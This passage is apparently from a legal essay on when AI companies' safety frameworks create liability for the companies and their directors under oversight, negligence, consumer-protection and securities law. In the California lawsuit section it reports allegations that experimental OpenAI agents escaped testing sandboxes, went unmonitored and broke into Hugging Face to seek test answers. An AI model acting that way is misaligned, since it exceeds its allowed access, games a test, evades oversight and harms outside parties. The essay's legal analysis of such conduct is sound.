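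A judge would also consider who caused the harm. Will stressed that Marriott was the victim of a crime, not the perpetrator, and Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to the board. An AI company could make the same argument if thieves stole its model's weights, or perhaps if criminals misused a model it had released. That defence would be much weaker if the company's own model did the damage without anyone directing it to, as when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing.

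### The framework as proof of what directors knew

A framework may be more useful to a shareholder as evidence of what directors knew than as a rule that binds them. It records what the company considers dangerous and which safeguards it considers necessary. A director who approved the framework and later read that a required safeguard was missing could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood the danger, even if the directors had no legal duty to follow the framework.

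However, directors can know that something is dangerous without knowing that it is illegal. Marriott's board had ranked cybersecurity as the company's greatest risk in 2016 and knew about the gaps in Starwood's systems. The shareholder argued that the directors must therefore have known that the company was violating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which, according to the defendants, requires a company's security practices to be "reasonable". Will rejected this because the complaint did not allege that the directors knew what the FTC required or that Marriott was falling short of it. She took the same view of state laws on notifying customers about a breach, holding that directors are not liable for violations they did not know about.

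Management's reports that it was fixing the gaps also helped the directors. Will thought the repairs had probably gone too slowly, but held that a failed attempt to solve a problem does not generally suggest bad faith. An AI company's board that learns of a framework breach and asks for a plan to correct it would have the same defence, even if the plan failed.

News of a framework breach is therefore most damaging to directors when the framework repeats what the law requires. If a company document states that a statute requires a test, a director who learns that staff skipped the test has in effect learned that the company broke the statute. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which shows how the company's practices fit legal requirements, is closer to this kind of document than its Preparedness Framework. Directors who learned of a breach of the Preparedness Framework would know that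 the company had lowered its own standards, but a shareholder would still need to identify a law that the company had broken.

### Massey claims and the Fox ruling

If breaking the safety policy also breaks a law, and directors decided to let the company break that law, a shareholder can bring a Massey claim. The claim is named after a 2011 case in which directors of the coal company Massey Energy allegedly knew of serious violations of mine-safety law. Delaware allows companies to pursue only "lawful business" by "lawful acts". Directors therefore cannot treat legal penalties as a cost of doing business, and the business judgment rule does not protect a decision to break the law.

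Lipton describes this as the outer limit of the idea that directors should serve shareholders, and traces it to concern for people other than shareholders. If directors let an AI company ignore its framework to keep up with a competitor, a judge will normally defer to that business reason. But if the decision breaks the law, the business reason is no defence, and a shareholder can use it as evidence of motive.

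Delaware oversight cases had generally involved statutes or regulations, but Laster (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation Derivative Litigation*, allowed a Massey claim to rest on defamation, a tort, or civil wrong, that judges largely developed. After the 2020 presidential election, Fox News broadcast claims that the voting-technology companies Dominion and Smartmatic had helped switch votes from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. Dominion sued for defamation, and Fox paid $787.5 million to settle. Fox's shareholders then tried to recover the company's losses from Rupert Murdoch, who chaired the board, and from other directors and officers.

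Laster wrote that the common law is "just as much 'the law' as statutory law", particularly when a doctrine is as well established as defamation. On this view, a company can break the law without violating a statute, which widens the range of claims a shareholder in an AI company might consider. But the defendants had not argued otherwise, so the court did not hear argument on the point. Laster called their silence sensible, which suggests he would have ruled against them.

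The ruling also offers little guidance on ordinary outside directors. Fox's board had eight members, so the shareholders had to disqualify four. Laster found that Murdoch faced a substantial risk of liability, and that his son Lachlan and two long-standing associates could not impartially decide whether to sue him. One of the associates had earned more than $230 million from companies affiliated with Murdoch. Because those four were enough, Laster did not have to decide whether the outside directors had done anything wrong.

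The case against Murdoch was strong because the complaint could quote him. He watched a press conference at which Trump's lawyers made their accusations, and texted that it was "Really crazy stuff. And damaging." He later testified that he had seen no evidence of fraud by Dominion and that he could have kept one of those lawyers, Rudy Giuliani, off the air. The defendants argued that knowing a claim is false is not the same as knowing it will lead to liability for defamation. Laster agreed that falsity was not enough, but considered the defamatory character of these claims "self-evident". For the purposes of the motion, he inferred that Murdoch knew the broadcasts were unlawful and let them continue.

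Most shareholders will not have evidence like this. As Laster noted, they will usually need to show a pattern of conduct. At an AI company, one notice about one missed test would probably not be enough. A series of notices about the same missing safeguard, each followed by another release, would be much more persuasive, provided that releasing the models without the safeguard was unlawful.

### Could a framework breach be negligence?

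The most obvious common-law wrong a careless AI company could commit is negligence, which means injuring someone by failing to take the reasonable care it owed them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because they help define what care is reasonable.

Kierans and colleagues start with a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one at the time, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Courts can therefore demand more care than an industry usually takes. Kierans and colleagues also cite the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The framework is voluntary, but its 2024 supplement suggests that organisations devise a plan to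 halt the development or deployment of a generative AI system that poses unacceptable risk. The 2023 White House commitments also named the NIST framework as one way for companies to develop shared standards. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a company without a plan to halt would be liable for any resulting damage, and that many AI companies appear to be in breach already.

That conclusion is too strong. NIST tells organisations to apply its framework "as best suits their needs", so a jury could find that a company had taken reasonable care without following every suggestion. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards are "not automatically binding". An injured person would also have to prove that the missing plan caused the injury, which could be very difficult if the model had passed through several companies before it caused harm.

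The more modest version of the argument is convincing, and it applies to a company's own framework as well as to NIST's. If a company publicly says that a test is necessary to prevent a catastrophe and then skips it, a jury will want to know why. The framework is evidence that the precaution was feasible and that the company understood the danger. But it should not settle whether the company was negligent. The tugboat case shows that a company is not excused by its industry's low standards, and by the same logic it need not be bound by its own unusually high ones. Otherwise a company that wrote a strict framework and fell slightly short would be worse off than a competitor that had promised nothing and done less.

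Even if an injured person wins, the shareholder still has to connect the company's negligence to what its directors knew. Negligence is only the minimum fault that makes a company liable, and people can fall below the standard of reasonable care on purpose. If a haulage company's directors know that its lorries have failing brakes and keep sending them out, the company is liable in negligence when one crashes, even though the directors acted knowingly. In principle, then, the company's negligence can also be a knowing violation of law by its directors.

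This is harder to show than it was for Fox. A broadcaster commits defamation when it airs the statement, so anyone who knowingly approves the broadcast approves the wrong itself. But negligence is not complete until someone is injured. When directors approve the release of an AI model, they usually know only that it might injure someone, and Laster accepted that assessing legal risk is part of a director's work. The Fox shareholders also accused the outside directors of consciously disregarding "the risk of tort liability". Laster let that claim continue because it arose from the same facts as the claim against Murdoch, so he did not decide whether disregarding a risk is enough.

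Directors can also honestly disagree about what is reasonable. The court in the tugboat case compared the cost of a precaution with the loss it could have prevented, and boards often make similar comparisons. Suppose directors decline to pay for monitoring that would increase the computing needed for a training run by a fifth. If a jury later decides that they should have paid, it has found that they weighed the cost and the risk wrongly, which is a failure of care that the company's charter will normally excuse. The FTC Act argument failed in Marriott for much the same reason, since a director who knows that the law requires reasonable security may not know that the company's security is unreasonable.

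Lipton's comparison with contracts suggests when a court might treat breaking a safety policy as a breach of law. She points out that tort victims can sometimes win punitive damages, which suggests that the law forbids the conduct rather than merely setting a price for it. Courts do not usually award punitive damages for ordinary negligence, but they may when a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. Directors who underestimate a safeguard's value therefore look more like directors who choose to break a contract, while those who approve a release knowing that it will probably injure people look more like the directors in a Massey case.

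A framework could help to show which of these describes a particular board. If it stated that releasing a model without a certain safeguard would put lives at unacceptable risk, and the directors approved a release after reading that the safeguard was missing, they would struggle to claim they thought the release was reasonable. They could still argue that the framework had been too cautious or that their lawyers had advised them the release was lawful, and a judge might believe them at trial. A claim based on deception would leave them less room to argue this way, because directors who know that the company is not doing what it tells the public it does can see that the statement is false, whatever they think reasonable care requires.

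## When does a broken safety promise violate consumer-protection law?

A broken safety promise violates consumer-protection law if the promise was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their decisions. The violation is misleading the public, so no other law has to require the company to keep the promise. For example, a company that says it tests every model before release and then skips one may be breaking the law even though no statute required the test. Deception is therefore the most direct way to turn a framework breach into a violation of positive law. A deception claim is much stronger when the statement is specific. No court appears to have decided whether a safety framework can deceive consumers.

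### The federal test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement, which courts have largely followed. The agency must show that a company made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone believed the statement.

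Google DeepMind has published a statement that it assesses each new frontier model for critical capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. If it released a major new model to the public without any assessment, that statement would plainly count as a representation. A reasonable reader would take it literally and be misled, and the footnote that exempts low-risk releases would not help. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material, meaning that they matter to consumers. Google could try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its customers ignore such documents, but the FTC would start with a good case.

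The FTC would find it much harder to bring a case over Anthropic's promise to "strive to avoid" making a safety goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it. This promise is also a representation, but a reasonable reader learns from it only that the company will try. The FTC would need evidence that Anthropic was not trying, such as an email telling staff to lower any goal they were about to miss. Even then, it is hard to imagine a customer who would have chosen a different chatbot had they known Anthropic was not trying.

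Many framework sentences fall between these two because they have more than one reading. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to operate independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model.

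An ambiguous statement can still be deceptive. Under the FTC's policy, if reasonable consumers could read a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false reading. OpenAI's explanation in the safety report would help it if people who had read the framework were likely to see the report too. Directors who honestly accepted their staff's reading of an unclear sentence would be safer than the company, even if the FTC later persuaded a court that the sentence was misleading.

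Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. An unfairness case does not depend on a promise, so a company could face one over a dangerous release even if it had never published a framework.

### The privacy precedent

The closest precedent for a promise made at a government's invitation comes from data protection. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it poorly. In 2000 the US Commerce Department and the European Commission agreed on a set of privacy principles, called Safe Harbor, that American companies could choose to follow. To receive European data under Safe Harbor, a company certified to the Commerce Department every year that it complied, and said so publicly. The FTC treated any false statement about compliance as deception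 under Section 5. The European Union's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015. Its replacement, Privacy Shield, worked in much the same way from 2016 until the court struck it down in 2020.

The FTC brought roughly forty cases under Safe Harbor and more under Privacy Shield. Most were against companies that claimed to hold a certification they had let lapse or had never obtained. In a few, including those against Google, Facebook and Myspace, the FTC accused the company of breaking the principles themselves. In 2011, it alleged that Google had used information from Gmail accounts to launch a social network called Buzz without giving users the notice and choice that the principles required.

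Google settled without paying a fine, which was typical because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Google agreed to set up a privacy programme and have independent auditors check it for twenty years. The FTC can seek penalties if a company later violates its settlement, and Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for violating this one.

These cases show that breaking a voluntary promise can be unlawful. By the same reasoning, the FTC could act against a company that told the public it was keeping the 2023 White House commitments or the 2024 Seoul commitments when it was not. But the privacy cases were easier for two reasons. First, the companies had certified their compliance every year, so the FTC could point to a recent, formal statement of fact. An AI company that signed a pledge in 2023 and has said nothing about it since has made a much less definite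 statement about what it does today. Second, the privacy principles told companies fairly clearly what to do, whereas many of the White House commitments were vague.

The companies also settled nearly all of these cases, so judges rarely examined the FTC's reasoning. An AI company with a large legal budget might prefer to litigate.

It is unclear whether the FTC would want to bring such a case. In 2024 it announced five cases against companies that had made false claims about AI or used it to deceive people. It brought similar cases in 2025 after the change of administration, including one against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. That September it ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they evaluated the safety of companion chatbots. But in December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool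 could write fake product reviews, saying the order unduly burdened innovation. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to look for such burdens.

By the end of 2025, the FTC was still willing to pursue false claims about what an AI product could do, but was reluctant to restrict the technology. A false statement in a safety framework is legally a false claim of this kind, but a case against a leading AI developer over how it tests its models would look politically more like a restriction. So far, the states have been more willing to sue than the FTC.

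### California's three branches

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of these.

The "unlawful" branch makes a violation of almost any other statute or regulation a violation of this consumer-protection law too. Google DeepMind's skipped assessment and Anthropic's weakened goal would fall under it only if they broke some other law, such as a statute requiring the company to follow its own written commitments.

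Under the "fraudulent" branch, the plaintiff has to prove that the practice is likely to deceive members of the public, but not that anyone intended to defraud them. The result for the two sentences would be much the same as under Section 5.

Courts have disagreed about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness, some require it to offend a policy found in existing law, and others use a test like the FTC's. Under any of these tests, the danger a practice creates matters more than whether it broke a promise. If Google DeepMind skipped an assessment that its safety framework calls for and the model then injured people, the framework would be evidence against the company, much as in a negligence case. Lowering a safety goal would be unlikely to count as unfair unless the company also did something dangerous.

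The state's attorney general can sue without showing that anyone lost money, and can seek civil penalties. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and on a claim of deception they must usually show that they relied on the false statement. They can win an injunction or restitution but not damages. Very few people probably bought a ChatGPT subscription because they had read the Preparedness Framework, so the attorney general is much more likely to sue than a customer is.

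### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, which is the company's non-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit arm, and up to a hundred unnamed parties. According to the filing, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents running on experimental models took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

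According to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly. It also said that it tested them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that these statements were misleading and that OpenAI deliberately leaves out of its experimental models the protections it builds into released ones. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

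The complaint's introduction also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", without naming the Preparedness Framework. Whether a policy was published matters because the public cannot be misled by a policy it has never seen. A rule in a published framework could itself be the misleading statement if OpenAI broke it. If OpenAI instead broke a confidential rule about sandboxes, the breach would be evidence that its public assurances were false, but the state would still have to identify those assurances.

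The state's best case seems to rest on OpenAI's assurances about monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring was reportedly not running at all on the model that broke into Hugging Face. If the state proves that, and proves that OpenAI had told the public it monitored such models, a judge would not need to decide how much monitoring counts as "robust", a vague word whose meaning OpenAI could dispute at length.

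Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The gap could support a claim of deception by omission, depending on how OpenAI presented the 27. If it implied that the list was complete, it would have misled readers. If it called them examples, or discovered the others later, the gap would be much weaker evidence of deception. The two counts may also define an incident differently. The state says it could not find out more because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

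The other claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. It does not depend on any promise, and it covers people who have never dealt with the defendant, such as the operators of a website that an escaped agent attacks. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was hazardous. Bonta will presumably argue that OpenAI also knew about the danger it was creating. OpenAI may answer that running a flawed test is very different from promoting lead paint for homes.

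California wants a court order to change how OpenAI works. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual deceptive communications as violations and set the penalty at $1,250 each. A widely read safety page could produce many violations if counted the same way, although judges can set a lower penalty.

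Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported the reply of OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. He said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Whether other labs have identified the same problem is relevant to whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably, but it does not answer the allegation of deception, which concerns what OpenAI told people about itself. The added safeguards may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they do not affect whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true when it made them.

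The suit is weeks old, and its allegations are untested. In a newsletter on 22 November, quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". The phrase gives a shareholder little support for an oversight claim, which requires a warning that reached the directors. Bonta was describing the company's conduct, and he has not named any director as a defendant. But if the state obtains documents showing which warnings went to the board, and they become public, a shareholder could use them.

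### Florida, and the nonprofits

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, mainly over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. It relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and also pleads negligence and public nuisance. Under Florida's test, which is close to the FTC's, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment.

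Most of the statements Florida attacks are advertisements, such as assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. But Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to put ChatGPT through adequate safety testing, citing the Preparedness Framework by name. By Florida's account, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before. It then spent a week on an evaluation that needed months, and Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. A member of the company's preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

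If true, these facts would make a general claim of thorough testing look misleading, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI breached its framework. Florida says the framework required extensive evaluation by specialists and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk, so it could argue that the strictest requirements did not apply. Much of the account also comes from press reports and interviews with former employees, which Florida would have to replace with testimony or documents at trial.

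Altman's position shows how much easier it is to hold someone responsible under consumer law than through an oversight claim. Florida says he is liable because he personally took part in the deception by directing and approving it, and the state does not have to show that he violated a duty to shareholders. It can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and Florida law calls a violation wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. An executive could meet that definition through carelessness, which is not enough to make a director liable for failed oversight.

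Florida's account of OpenAI's board may help some directors, because those whom management misled can say they did not know about a breach. Florida alleges that Altman told the board at a December 2022 meeting that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that the directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. He also allegedly failed to mention that the company had released a product without completing a required safety review. Ignorance would be a less convincing excuse for later directors, who knew that their predecessors had dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being candid with the board, especially if they simply accepted management's word on safety.

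By Boone's count, at least seven other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed its case. A separate coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from the company about the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court under the Unfair Competition Law. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) identifies the plaintiffs as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. They want the court to block the development of the companies' models. They have not sued any executive or director.

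The nonprofits' case starts from the companies' own warnings about AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's statement to prospective investors that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits add that the companies "are not wrong" about these dangers.

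This approach makes it harder to argue that the companies hid the danger. It suits the "unfair" and "unlawful" branches better, because a practice can be unfair or unlawful even if the company admits it is dangerous. The nonprofits must also show that they lost their own money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can do this by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it is challenging, as long as it didn't do so merely to bring a lawsuit. Even if the nonprofits can sue, they are asking a judge to stop much of an industry, far more than California is asking for.

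### The company's defences

OpenAI will probably defend some of these statements as puffery, meaning that they were too vague or aspirational for a reasonable person to rely on. Florida objects, for example, to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". Taken alone, that is close to what every company says, and a court could easily dismiss it as puffery. It becomes more damaging next to a factual claim, because a consumer who reads that a company cares about safety and also that it tests every model may reasonably treat the first as a summary of the second. Companies have a similar defence against investors, although courts may read the same words differently for that audience.

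A company can also argue that its statement was a promise about the future, and that it did not lie if it made the promise sincerely and later changed its mind. The FTC has nevertheless treated broken promises to consumers as deceptive. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' personal information and then tried to sell that information. The deception was unusually clear because the promise was absolute and customers had relied on it when they handed over their data.

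OpenAI's best-known numerical promise is a harder case. In 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people, over four years. Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2% and that OpenAI then dissolved it. OpenAI could reply that the four years had not ended and that it continued similar work elsewhere. Florida presents this as background on Altman's management and does not include the pledge in its list of deceptive statements, perhaps because it probably led few people to subscribe to ChatGPT.

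The best defence for a company accused of breaking a framework is probably that the promise was not material to its customers. Most people who use a chatbot want to know whether it works and is safe for them, and they may not care how the company tests unreleased models. OpenAI has said that the July incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products, so a customer arguably got what they paid for.

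California's courts have not accepted that reasoning for other products. In a 2011 case about locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", the state's Supreme Court held that buyers could sue even though the locks worked, because some people care where a product comes from and decide what to pay for it partly on that basis. Some customers may likewise prefer not to pay a company that endangers others. Business customers have a more practical interest in safety. A bank that connects an AI agent to its own systems has good reason to ask whether the developer can control its agents, and might well read a safety framework before signing a contract.

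Companies may also object that a safety framework is a technical policy for governments and researchers, not an advertisement. Section 5 covers practices in commerce generally, so the FTC does not have to prove that a document is an advertisement. But the FTC judges a statement aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Specialists are harder to mislead because they read footnotes and notice how much a word like "sufficiently" leaves to the company's judgment.

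The objection also has a constitutional side, since the First Amendment protects a company's contributions to public debate much more strongly than its advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California activist accused Nike of lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had defended itself in press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that these statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own operations to people likely to influence buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then declined to decide it, and the parties settled before any court found whether the statements were false.

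Like the statements in *Kasky*, an AI company's framework describes the company's own operations, and journalists and business customers rely on it when they compare developers. Under that court's reasoning, a sentence about which tests the company runs could be commercial speech even though the company wrote it for experts. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much closer to political argument, and a court would probably protect them.

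### What directors would have to know

If the company were found to have deceived consumers, a shareholder could point to a violation of law, which a breach of the safety framework alone does not establish. The finding would not show that the directors acted in bad faith, because a company can deceive people by mistake. For example, marketing staff may describe a test that engineers stopped running months earlier, and the directors may know nothing about it.

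The shareholder would need to show that the directors knew what the company was telling the public and knew it was untrue. At Anthropic, both facts could appear in the board's own papers, which include the policy and notices of serious breaches. Anthropic's directors would be in a worse position than Marriott's, who could say they did not know what the law considered reasonable security. Most directors understand that a company may not tell its customers something false about safety. Anthropic's directors could still say they thought the statement was too vague to mislead anyone or did not matter to customers, and legal advice to that effect would help them.

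Directors would find it harder to defend leaving a false statement on the company's website than declining to pay for an expensive safeguard. Correcting the statement costs almost nothing, so a board that knew it was false and left it up would have to explain why it wanted the public to keep believing it.

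## When does a safety framework expose a company and its directors under securities law?

A safety framework can expose a company under securities law if it contains a specific false statement that matters to investors and costs them money. As with consumer deception, investors do not have to show that the company broke another law. Directors are most exposed when their company first sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026. If the offering document was misleading about safety, investors can seek damages from each director who cannot prove that they took reasonable care to check it.

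### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the main federal rule against securities fraud. An investor who sues under it must prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement about something material, and did so on purpose or with severe recklessness. The investor must also prove that they relied on the statement when buying or selling shares, and lost money because it was false or misleading.

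A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. Investors have more reason than customers to care how a company tests unreleased models. If an experimental model attacks someone else's website, the company may have to pay for the damage, which could hurt shareholders even if chatbot subscribers lose nothing.

In 2024, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the rule over half-truths but not pure omissions. Investors therefore can't bring this claim against a company that skips a safety test and publishes nothing about testing, but they may be able to if it publishes the results of its other tests in a way that implies the list is complete.

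Intent is usually the hardest part of a fraud claim. Before discovery, investors must plead facts that make fraud at least as likely as any innocent explanation. If OpenAI honestly read its framework differently from the Midas Project, for example, it would have a good defence to fraud, though not necessarily to a charge of deceiving consumers.

Investors in listed companies can prove reliance more easily. Courts presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has told the public, so an investor can sue over a framework they never read. Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales, such as the roughly $6.6 billion of shares that current and former OpenAI employees sold in October 2025. But a private buyer must prove they personally relied on the false statement, and may have agreed in the contract that they relied on no statements outside it.

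Directors are not automatically responsible for what their company publishes, because under Janus, a 2011 Supreme Court decision, only the person with "ultimate authority" over a statement counts as having made it. Anthropic's board approves every change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so investors could argue that the directors share that authority. Investors can also sue people who control a company that committed fraud, though a director who acted in good faith and did not bring about the fraud has a defence.

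### Misleading registration statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher on directors. It covers the registration statement a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, including the prospectus that investors receive. If the statement was materially misleading when it took effect, people who bought the shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the offering. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead them, and they usually do not need to have read the document. They can also sue if the statement left out a fact that SEC rules required the company to disclose.

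The company has almost no defence except that the falsehood did not cause the loss. A director can also prove due diligence, meaning that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. In the leading case, from 1968, an outside director of BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, had joined the board about a month before the offering. The court held him liable because he had accepted other people's assurances without checking the prospectus himself.

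A director of an AI company would need to ask similar questions about safety. If the draft prospectus describes how the company tests its models, a careful director would ask whether staff have reported any departures from that process. A director who had been notified of a serious framework breach, but let the prospectus describe the framework as though it were working, would have great difficulty proving due diligence.

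Investors suing under Section 11 cannot recover more than the offering price. An outside director who did not know about the falsehood generally pays only a share of the damages that reflects their responsibility. Investors must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about Slack. Tracing becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling older shares on the same market.

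Both federal claims differ from an oversight claim in who can sue, who gets the money and how much fault is necessary:

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 | Oversight claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Investors who bought or sold shares, or the SEC | Investors who bought shares sold under the registration statement | A shareholder, on the company's behalf |
| Who receives damages | The investors | The investors | The company |
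| Directors' state of mind | Intent to deceive, or severe recklessness | Carelessness is enough, and directors must prove they were careful | Bad faith |
| Main thing to prove | A false or misleading statement that caused a loss | A misleading registration statement | A knowing failure to oversee the company |

The charter clauses that excuse careless directors in Delaware do not apply to either federal claim. In practice, though, the company and its insurers pay nearly all settlements. In a rare exception, WorldCom's former outside directors paid about $25 million of their own money in 2005 to settle claims over the telecom company's bond offerings.

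### Codes of conduct and safety figures

Investors, like consumers, cannot sue over puffery, and courts have often treated codes of conduct as puffery. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had concealed a close personal relationship with a contractor and submitted inaccurate expense reports. Shareholders argued that the company's code of ethics, which he had promoted, had misled them. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the claim, reasoning that a code of conduct sets standards for behavior without guaranteeing that people will always meet them.

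The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached a similar result in 2019. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules on government health programmes. Regulators later barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers for serious violations. The court called the suit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and found the statements too generic for investors to rely on.

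An AI company would cite both cases. The rulings would probably protect Anthropic's promise to "strive to avoid" weakening its safety goals, which is about as aspirational as anything in Hewlett-Packard's code. They offer less protection to a company that says it performs a particular test.

Courts have allowed claims over more concrete safety statements. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, investors brought a federal securities suit alleging that the company had boasted of a low accident rate while under-reporting injuries. This suit was separate from the Delaware case that gave the Massey claim its name. A federal judge in West Virginia let it proceed in 2012, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. Massey had also told investors that safety came first. Such a statement would often be puffery, but investors can check it against an accident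 rate.

BP faced a similar suit after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, also in 2010. Investors based their claims partly on BP's statements about how widely it was applying a new safety-management system. They alleged that BP had failed to disclose that the system did not cover rigs it hired from contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas dismissed many of the claims but allowed some about the system to continue. AI companies could face similar claims if they describe their monitoring in general terms without disclosing that it excludes experimental models.

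BP's investors then had trouble showing what the alleged falsehood had cost them. Those who bought before the explosion wanted to recover the whole fall in the share price, arguing that BP had hidden the risk that caused it. In 2015 the Fifth Circuit upheld a ruling that they could not sue as a class, because some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Investors in AI companies might face the same objection, since many buy knowing that the technology is dangerous.

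The SEC has also penalised companies for safety claims that no law required them to make. Before a dam in Brazil collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the mining company Vale claimed in its sustainability reports that it followed the "strictest international practices". The SEC alleged that Vale knew the dam did not meet those standards, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. Companies publish sustainability reports largely to reassure outsiders, as they do safety frameworks.

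### The SolarWinds Security Statement

The closest precedent for a safety framework is probably the Security Statement that the software company SolarWinds put on its website in late 2017. SolarWinds wrote it mainly for customers who wanted to know whether its products were safe to use. The company told them that it followed a NIST cybersecurity framework, developed its software securely, monitored its network, enforced strong passwords and limited access to sensitive systems.

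In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, who ran its security. By then Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to its Orion software, which up to 18,000 customers had downloaded. The SEC alleged that the company's staff knew the Security Statement was false. SolarWinds had routinely given employees more access than they needed, and one server had the password "solarwinds123". Brown had warned colleagues in 2018 that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable.

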